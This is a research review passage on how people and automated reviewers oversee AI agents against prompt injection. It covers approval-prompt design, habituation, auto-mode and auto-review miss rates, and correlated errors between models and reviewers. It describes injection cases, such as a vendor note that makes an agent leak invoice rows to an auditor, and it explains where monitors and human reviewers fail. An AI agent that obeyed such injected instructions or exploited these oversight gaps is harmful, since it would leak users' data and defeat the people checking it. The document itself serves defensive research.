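*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison, in which people and six agents were given the same booby-trapped web pages. In one attack, a pop-up privacy policy contained malicious commands and a false justification for collecting data the task didn't require. Of 39 people, 38 accepted the policy and 35 (90%) then entered the sensitive data. The attack's success rate against agents ranged from 18% for Operator to 74% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People did worse than every agent, though Operator's rate was low partly because it finished only about half the tasks.

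People also did badly when a form asked for irrelevant information, such as a credit score when booking a flight. They entered it 74% of the time, compared with 77% for Claude and 8% to 26% for the other five agents. The request was in plain view and fit the task about as poorly as an injected instruction might.

These human rates are probably higher than they would be in real life. Participants had nothing to lose because they used an invented person's details, and some may have thought the task was to fill in every box. Chen and colleagues also report conflicting human rates for some other attacks, such as 36% and 77% for the same pre-selected paid subscription. Still, someone who accepts a malicious privacy policy on their own screen is unlikely to stop an agent from accepting it.

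### Stronger agents and rarer attacks

All the agents in HAT-Lab and the dark-patterns study are now out of date. In preliminary tests, 98.9% of HAT-Lab's attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, and none of the five other models resisted more than about 7% of them. Attacks succeeded far less often against newer models in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The competition used different attacks, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a person supervising a current agent would probably see it go wrong much less often.

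An agent that rarely fails could make the reviewer's job harder. In the coding study, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure. When one correct solution came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If a single success is enough to make people less attentive, an agent that has worked well for months would leave its user badly prepared for an attack. The attacks that still get past a strong model may also be more plausible, although nobody has tested whether people find those harder to spot.

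Two newer studies suggest that a better view of the agent doesn't solve this by itself. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents on live websites in four ways. When oversight centred on a plan, the agent took fewer problematic actions. But once such an action was visible, people who had worked from a plan weren't correspondingly better at stopping it. Whether they stepped in depended partly on whether they could tell, while the agent was working, that their judgement was needed.

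## Approval prompts and how their design changes what people check

When people oversaw agents on live websites, one difficulty was knowing when the agent needed their judgement. An approval prompt removes that difficulty, but how well people judge depends partly on what the prompt shows and how many prompts they have already answered.

### What triggers a prompt and what it shows

Some agents ask permission before every command or file change. Others ask only when an action matches a list of dangerous patterns or when the system estimates that the risk is high. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, an enclosed area with limited access to files and the internet. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), Codex requests approval when it needs to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's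 illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user.

An approval prompt often contains only a short description or the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

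To judge a request, a person needs to know what they originally allowed, exactly what the agent is about to do, and how the agent's earlier steps connect the two. Most prompts show only part of what the agent is about to do and leave out the other two.

### One email, two prompts

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains an injected instruction, and then copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor.

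Suppose the agent tries to email the file and the approval prompt shows only the action: "Email report.csv to the auditor?" Even an attentive user has no reason to refuse, because they wanted the auditor to receive something, the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

A fuller prompt could put two more lines beside the question:

- Your instruction: send the auditor summary totals only.
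- Source of this request: after reading a vendor's note, the agent copied raw invoice rows into report.csv.

The user no longer has to remember the instruction or reconstruct what the agent did, but still has to notice that the two lines conflict.

Hossain and colleagues tested prompts of this kind on 80 volunteers, who each decided on 12 requests. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four designs:

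| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with one sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

People who were shown more information approved fewer unsafe requests but also refused more legitimate ones. Between the first design and the last, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 and reluctance to object (c) fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. The fuller prompts therefore seem to have made people better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones and also more willing to refuse. The figures are rough because they pool everyone's answers.

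The study can't show whether the original instruction or the log helped more, because the third design added both at once. The fourth design's advantage over the third is also uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

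The fourth design took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description. Over 100 prompts, that adds up to about 28 minutes, so a design that works for an occasional email may be impractical for every command.

### The person in the security loop

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that all of them kept a person in the security loop, though not always through approval prompts. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working, 16 let people limit in advance which files, tools or networks it could use, and 14 let them write rules for its behaviour.

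Wang and colleagues argue that agent security is fundamentally a problem of interaction between people and agents. It depends on whether an action matches the user's wishes, and a request such as "fix this bug" leaves many of those wishes unstated. Even a perfect model can't recover a preference that the user never expressed. Attackers can also target a model that checks another model's actions. People therefore have to state or confirm what they want, but current products make this so tiring that users end up choosing between constant prompts and an agent with too much freedom.

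The point about missing information is a good reason to ask the user about unclear cases, but it doesn't justify a prompt for every command. The argument that no deployed system trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe is weaker, because OpenAI released an automatic reviewer for Codex that same month, and Anthropic made one the default for many users in August.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could not inspect and could adjust only slightly.

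### How often people approve

People rarely refuse approval prompts, and many avoid them altogether. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of prompts according to the company's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). According to the second post, 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

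A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Comparing commands with plans is more informative. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, but a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

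In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). About three-quarters said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

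### Habituation

People respond less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence, an effect psychologists call habituation. Approval prompts are especially likely to cause it because clicking "allow" lets the work continue and almost never has bad results. Eventually people approve a prompt because it looks like the previous ones, before taking in what they are approving.

Researchers observed this with security warnings long before agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought if the dialogs resembled familiar ones. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of browser warnings about insecure connections, but the study they cite is about security analysts' views of alarms, so the figure needs better support. They also point out that browser makers kept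 the warnings but simplified the language, showed them less often and made the safe choice automatic, and that more people then heeded them.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

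This fits habituation well, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the moment for the dangerous prompt. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and people may be more careful on a real project.

### Letting a model decide

Anthropic's alternative to prompts is auto mode, in which a second model decides whether an action may go ahead. The process works as follows:

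1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo.
2. For most other actions, a fast filter decides whether to allow them. It is tuned to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

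The deciding model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so an instruction injected into a web page never reaches it. If the agent tries to send passwords to an unknown website, the model only has to determine whether the user asked for that.

OpenAI's Auto-review also has a separate agent judge requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that it cuts the number of times Codex stops for a person about 200-fold. The companies published these miss rates:

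| Who decides | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| People | One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers | 86% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's auto mode, earlier test | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Anthropic's auto mode, earlier test | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Artificial actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
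| OpenAI's Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |

Auto mode raised few false alarms in the earlier tests, blocking 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for its human testers, but the rate can hardly matter when they refused so few dangerous commands.

OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers attacks that steal secrets, upload data or run hostile code. When Trębacz and colleagues included deletion and data tampering, the rate rose to 9.8%, though they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

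The two companies designed most of these tests themselves. The systems do worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Anthropic found the same weakness on a smaller scale. In most of the misses it examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. This supports Wang and colleagues' point that a model can't supply permission the user never gave.

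Newer models resist prompt injection well enough that automatic approval adds little protection. In outside tests that Anthropic commissioned, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate without it was only 0.09%. Auto-review made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%.

Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. But most users will encounter it first, because by November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

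### Designs that might make people check

Other designs keep the user's decision but change when or how the agent asks for it. They rest on different ideas about why people approve bad requests, and researchers have tested only some of them on people:

| Design | How it should help | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only for serious or irreversible actions | Each prompt stays unusual enough to notice | One short simulation, with no clear benefit |
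| Source and original instruction in the prompt | People have the facts they need | 80 volunteers, with fewer unsafe approvals |
| A question before approval | People have to read the request to answer | A pilot with no published results |
| Rules the user sets in advance | People decide once, without time pressure | 113 participants, with worse protection |
| Fixed rules about trusted data | The agent asks less often | None, only tests of software |

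#### Fewer prompts and standing rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and sent the other ten to the participant to decide, including all seven that went beyond the task.

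The second group saw far fewer harmless prompts but was no stricter, blocking 53.9% of the excessive actions compared with 59.6% for the first group, which saw everything. This is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts automatically make people more careful, but the first group spent less than two and a half minutes on its decisions, so it had little time to become habituated. Some participants may also have liked the extra actions, since at least 84% of each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

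A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only 40% of the excessive actions. When the assistant asked about one of these actions, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt.

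Yan's results don't explain why the rules backfired. Writing them may have reassured people, as the alerts did for some HAT-Lab participants. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the rules group.

The timing of prompts may matter as well as their number. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Salerno and colleagues report that their 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end, though this preference doesn't show that they caught more errors.

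#### Asking a question first

A comprehension gate makes people show that they understand an action before they can approve it. For the auditor's email, they might have to say what the attachment contains. Anyone who can't answer has to look, and anyone who had a slight doubt but didn't report it gets a reason to act on it.

Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1* describes a pilot study, presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, that compares ordinary confirmation with two kinds of gate in high-school computer science classes. In one, students predict what the agent will do before they approve it. In the other, the agent writes the verification question. The pilot also examines whether people can safely rely on such questions if an attacker has compromised the agent. Sabri records the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The published abstract doesn't give the number of students or any results,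 and the poster isn't online.

#### Fixed rules and measures of human load

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, remove the need for some approval prompts by labeling all data as trusted or untrusted and tracking the labels as the agent works. The agent can act without approval if only trusted data has influenced its decision, but once it has read an outside email, it must ask before doing anything consequential.

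The user can also endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can read it once and mark it as trusted, which replaces ten prompts with one. A mistake then matters more, because wrongly endorsing the email would let through every harmful request in it.

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent relies on people. Let v be the number of times the agent needs a person's approval or endorsement during a task. The first measure, human-in-the-loop (HITL) load, adds these up over the tasks the agent completes:

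HITL load = sum of v over all completed tasks

The second, the task completion rate at k, is the share of all n tasks that the agent completes with no more than k interruptions each:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v ≤ k) / n

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three of them with zero, one and three interruptions, and fails the fourth after five. Its HITL load counts only the interruptions in completed tasks, so it is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@k is the share of all tasks completed with at most k interruptions, so TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@3 is 75%. The two measures need to be read together because an agent can lower its load by failing at difficult tasks.

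On one benchmark, the new agent reduced human-in-the-loop load by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier design and completed up to 9% more tasks without interruption. On another, it needed no interruptions. These results come from running the software and assume that a person would approve every necessary request. The measures count interruptions but don't capture how hard each decision is or whether people get it right.

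In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) aim to avoid repeated confirmations even when a task depends on untrusted information. Their agent controls a computer through its screen, and the model that plans its actions sees only the trusted parts. A second model reads the rest but can't act. For example, a user might ask for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent might find a package name in a forum post. Before using the name, the system works out the answer from trusted sources without looking at the post, and checks that the two match. The user needs to specify the task clearly and list trusted websites and contacts at the start.

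On one benchmark, this agent completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for an earlier secure design, and no attack succeeded. Seip and colleagues cite confirmation fatigue as a reason for their approach, but their experiments didn't measure how people respond to prompts. The results are good evidence that an agent can manage with fewer confirmations, but they don't show that people would check the remaining ones more carefully.

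## Measuring what a human reviewer adds

The fifth premise of the case for human review is that what the reviewer stops would otherwise have got through.

### Catching what the detector misses

A reviewer's average catch rate covers all attacks, including those the detector would have blocked. The added value of review depends instead on the conditional catch rate, which is the share of the detector's misses that the reviewer catches. If the detector misses a share m of attacks and the reviewer catches a share h of those, the share that gets through is:

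m(1 − h)

In this invented example, an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of which follow injected instructions, and a detector stops 90 of those 100. A reviewer who catches 25% of any set of attacks stops an average of 2.5 of the remaining ten, so 7.5 get through. A reviewer who catches only 5% of the detector's misses stops an average of 0.5.

These two reviewers could get the same score when working alone. Each row below describes someone who would catch 25 of the 100 attacks:

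| Reviewer's errors | Caught among the 90 the detector stops | Caught among the 10 it misses | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the detector's | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25% |
| Mostly the same as the detector's | 24.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Mostly on attacks the detector stops | 15 | 10 | 100% |

Review also interrupts legitimate work. A reviewer with a 2% false-alarm rate wrongly stops about 2,000 of the 99,900 legitimate actions. That is 800 needless stops for each extra attack stopped when h is 25%, and 4,000 when h is 5%. If each needless stop costs £2, review saves money only if the average attack would do more than about £1,600 of damage when h is 25%, or £8,000 when h is 5%. These figures leave out the time the reviewer spends reading everything else.

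None of the experiments on human review described so far measured h. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands comes closest because it has results for testers and auto mode on the same commands. Testers missed 86% of them and auto mode missed 11%. If their errors were unrelated, testers would have refused about 14% of the commands that auto mode missed, stopping another 1.5% of all the dangerous commands. But the two miss rates are compatible with testers refusing none of the commands that auto mode missed, or all of them.

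The attacks that prompt-injection detectors miss can be about as effective as the ones they catch. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of these detectors, the attacks that two production detectors missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for the attacks they caught.

### Power to stop and power to override

So far the reviewer can stop an action the detector allowed but can't release one it blocked. If blocking needs the reviewer's agreement, review can make an agent less safe. In the invented example, a reviewer who recognises 25% of the flagged attacks would release 67.5 of the 90 that the detector blocked, reducing the total stopped to 22.5.

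Claude Code's auto mode gives users this power after repeated blocks.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) compare two rules for yes-or-no decisions such as diagnoses. One gives a yes only if both the person and the AI say yes, and the other gives a yes if either does. They note that requiring agreement may be more accurate when the condition is rare, because it reduces false alarms. But a missed attack and a needless stop lower accuracy by the same amount. If 1 action in 1,000 is an attack, a reviewer who approves everything is 99.9% accurate but misses every attack.

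Most research on people working with AI has given the person the final say. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring the gap between two averages in standard deviations (Hedges' g). Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

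People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. When the same experimenters tested bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

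In more than 95% of these systems, the person decided after seeing the AI's answer. The losses are therefore evidence about the harm of letting people override a better system. They are much weaker evidence about a reviewer who can only block what the detector let through, since that reviewer can't release an attack the detector has blocked.

Later work on generative AI found the same overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search 420 papers and extract 1,955 results, though the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Among the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Results tended to be better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In agent security,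 for example, a detector might search documents for hidden instructions while the user answers only questions about what they authorised.

The design of the experiments may explain some of the losses. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with feedback on the correct answers. Those conditions tended to show better results, particularly when the AI also explained its answers. No study had directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the better results. Users of agents often get little such feedback, because a successful attack may leave no visible sign.

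### Where people and AI make the same errors

The conditional catch rate falls below the average when the reviewer and the detector find the same attacks difficult. Both are likely to notice an open command to ignore earlier instructions, but may accept a plausible request like Olivia Sanchez's contract email. Their errors are more likely to differ when each has information the other lacks. For instance, software can read white text on a white page, while a user may know that their builder never asks for payment in advance.

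Medical studies show how much this can matter. Campagner and colleagues collected seven in which clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Their published counts make it possible to calculate how often clinicians were right when the AI was wrong. These are the results for four of the studies:

| Task | Clinicians right overall, working alone | Right when the AI was wrong, before seeing its answer | Right when the AI was wrong, after seeing its answer |
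|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 52% | 42% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 86% |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 33% | 29% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 73% | 66% |

In the colorectal study, 21 specialists worked with a real AI tool. If their errors had been unrelated to the tool's, they would have been right on about 77% of the cases it got wrong. Working alone, they were right on only 52% of them. The tool's advice lowered this to 42%, because on those cases they gave up 540 correct diagnoses and gained only 245.

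Seeing the AI's answer had this effect in six of the seven studies. The exception was the spinal X-ray study, where clinicians' errors were almost unrelated to the AI's and the final decisions were 9 percentage points more accurate than those of either the clinicians or the AI alone. That result needs caution because Campagner and colleagues describe seven orthopaedists and 12 images, which would give 84 judgements, but their results contain 288.

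A reviewer who sees the detector's verdict first may therefore catch fewer of its misses than one who judges independently. The medical cases also weren't chosen to deceive anyone, whereas an attacker can look for instructions that fool both the reviewer and the detector.

### A second model in place of the person

A second model could check an agent's actions faster and more cheaply than a person, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

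That measure doesn't apply directly to a choice between blocking and allowing, because with only two options, two wrong answers are always identical. What matters then is how often both models are wrong on the same case. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on an earlier measure of this, called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

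Here c_obs is the share of cases where both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. A score of 0 means their errors overlap no more than by chance, and 1 means they overlap completely.

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. If the actual share is 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of cases, and the first is wrong on 10%, so the second corrects only 45% of the first's errors, even though it is right on 90% of all cases.

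Goel and colleagues extended the measure to include the probabilities models assign each answer, then applied it to 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

Newer models also share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two models have the same error rate e and an error correlation of ρ, the share of the first model's errors that the second corrects is:

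h = (1 − e)(1 − ρ)

With an error rate of 8%, h is 0.92 × 0.44, or about 40%.

The small open models in the study were right only 66% of the time on average. Their errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the larger models (0.07). A similar calculation suggests that a small model would correct about 55% of a leading model's errors, more than a second leading model would. It would also be wrong about a third of the time when the leading model was right, so using it as a reviewer could cause many false alarms.

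Adding more models has limited benefits. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three such tests. That comparison favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most human annotators had chosen. It also covers only how much people's errors overlap with one another, not how much they overlap with a model's errors.

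A majority vote can reject a correct answer that only a few models give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%). For blocking attacks, letting any one model stop an action would make more use of the differences between models, but it would also combine all their false alarms.

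These studies did not test prompt injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's rewritten emails provide more direct evidence, since they often fooled models other than the one they were written for. Correlated errors therefore reduce what a second model adds, but a person could still add less than that model. Choosing between them requires testing both on the inputs that the same detector missed.

### Rare attacks and wandering attention

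In the invented example, 1 action in 1,000 is an attack. Once the detector has removed 90 of the 100 attacks, the reviewer has to find the other 10 among about 99,900 actions, or roughly 1 in 10,000. A better detector makes the remaining attacks rarer still, which may lower the reviewer's conditional catch rate.

People miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes Wolfe and colleagues' first experiment on this, a search task in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners and is hard to reduce.

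*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (g = −1.80), but their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, so the average may overstate the effect. In most comparisons, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and few comparisons went below 1%, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 is well below the range usually tested.

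People became even more reluctant when told after every trial whether they were right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there was no target. This complicates Berger and colleagues' case for feedback. Reviewers might learn from it when to trust a detector, but they would also learn that attacks are rare.

The effect may extend to written messages. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock trained 30 students to recognise phishing and then gave them 300 emails. The share of malicious emails was 20%, 5% or 1%, with a separate group for each rate, according to *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*. Students detected malicious emails less accurately at 1%. Only three of the 300 emails were malicious at that rate, so this result rests on very few attacks.

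Attention also drifts during long searches. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Mind wandering could be one reason Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, though habituation would also explain it.

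Planting extra targets may help reviewers catch rare ones. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people readier to report targets later, when they were rare again. An employer could mix harmless test attacks into the requests that staff review. But if this mainly makes people readier to object, it will also produce more false alarms.

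### Estimating what both missed

Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many attacks both the detector and the reviewer missed. The overlap between their catches gives an estimate, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the reviewer catches 20 attacks, the detector catches 90, and 18 of these are the same attacks. The estimated total is:

20 × 90 / 18 = 100

The detector found 90 attacks, including 18 of the 20 (90%) that the reviewer found. If it also found 90% of all attacks, there were 100 in total. Together the two found 20 + 90 − 18 = 92 different attacks, so they missed about eight.

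The calculation assumes that the reviewer's catches are a fair sample of all attacks. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. In the invented example with mostly shared errors, the reviewer catches 25 attacks and the detector 90, with 24.5 in common. The formula gives a total of about 92 attacks, but the true total is 100. It implies that only about one attack escaped both, when 9.5 did. Attacks that neither could ever detect would not affect the estimate, however many there were.

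*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) provides real counts for two automatic methods of finding injections in CVs. Both methods flagged 517 CVs, one alone flagged 276, the other alone flagged 85, and neither flagged the remaining 61,151. If every flag were correct and the methods' errors were unrelated, the total would be:

793 × 602 / 517 = 923

That would leave about 45 injections that both methods missed. Some of the flags were probably mistaken, so the researchers also checked samples by hand, including 100 of the CVs that neither method had flagged. With 45 injections among 61,151 CVs, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none. But finding none would also be consistent with injections in up to about 3% of the CVs, or some 1,800. Testing the estimate would require checking far more unflagged CVs.

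### An experiment to measure added value

An experiment can avoid this problem because the researchers plant the attacks and know how many there are. One suitable design would work as follows:

1. The researchers record an agent doing ordinary office tasks. Each case has two matched versions, one with an injected instruction and one in which a similar instruction is legitimate. Sanchez's request for an acknowledgement, for example, could appear once when the user had asked only for a summary and once when the user had authorised replies.
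2. They keep only the attacks that the agent carries out. The set includes open commands, unrelated requests, plausible requests and hidden text.
3. They run the detector on every case and record which attacks it misses.
4. They randomly assign reviewers and models to the conditions below, using the same cases in each.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detector alone | Its miss rate m and its false alarms |
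| Person alone | The person's average catch rate |
| Detector and person, either can stop an action | The conditional catch rate h and the added false alarms |
| Detector and person, the person can override a block | Attacks that the person releases |
| Detector and second model, either can stop an action | Whether a model could replace the person |

Some reviewers should give their own verdict before they see the detector's, as the clinicians did. This would show whether the detector's verdict changes their minds. Others should see it from the start, because committing to an answer first may make people more careful. All reviewers need to be able to stop the agent, so that the experiment records what they do as well as what they notice.

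The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of attacks the detector missed than on the total number of attacks. Estimating a conditional catch rate of about 25% to within 5 percentage points takes nearly 300 independent judgements of missed attacks. If the detector misses 10% of attacks, finding 300 different misses would take about 3,000 attacks. To keep attacks fairly rare, each person could review 300 actions that include three of these misses, so 100 people would provide 300 judgements. A comparison group of reviewers who see attacks in half of their actions would show how much rarity lowers the catch rate.

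Reviewers' verdicts on the same attack are not fully independent, because some attacks are hard for everyone. Ignoring this can mislead. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they treated ten models' votes on 100 items as 1,000 separate observations, but in 52% when they counted each item once. An analysis of human reviewers should therefore allow for differences between attacks as well as between people.

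For a fair comparison, the researchers should set the second model to raise false alarms at the same rate as the human reviewer. They can then weigh the harm each prevents against the resources it uses, including the reviewer's time. The experiment also needs a round in which attackers know who or what will check the agent's actions, since an attacker who expects a human reviewer can write the request to look right to a person.
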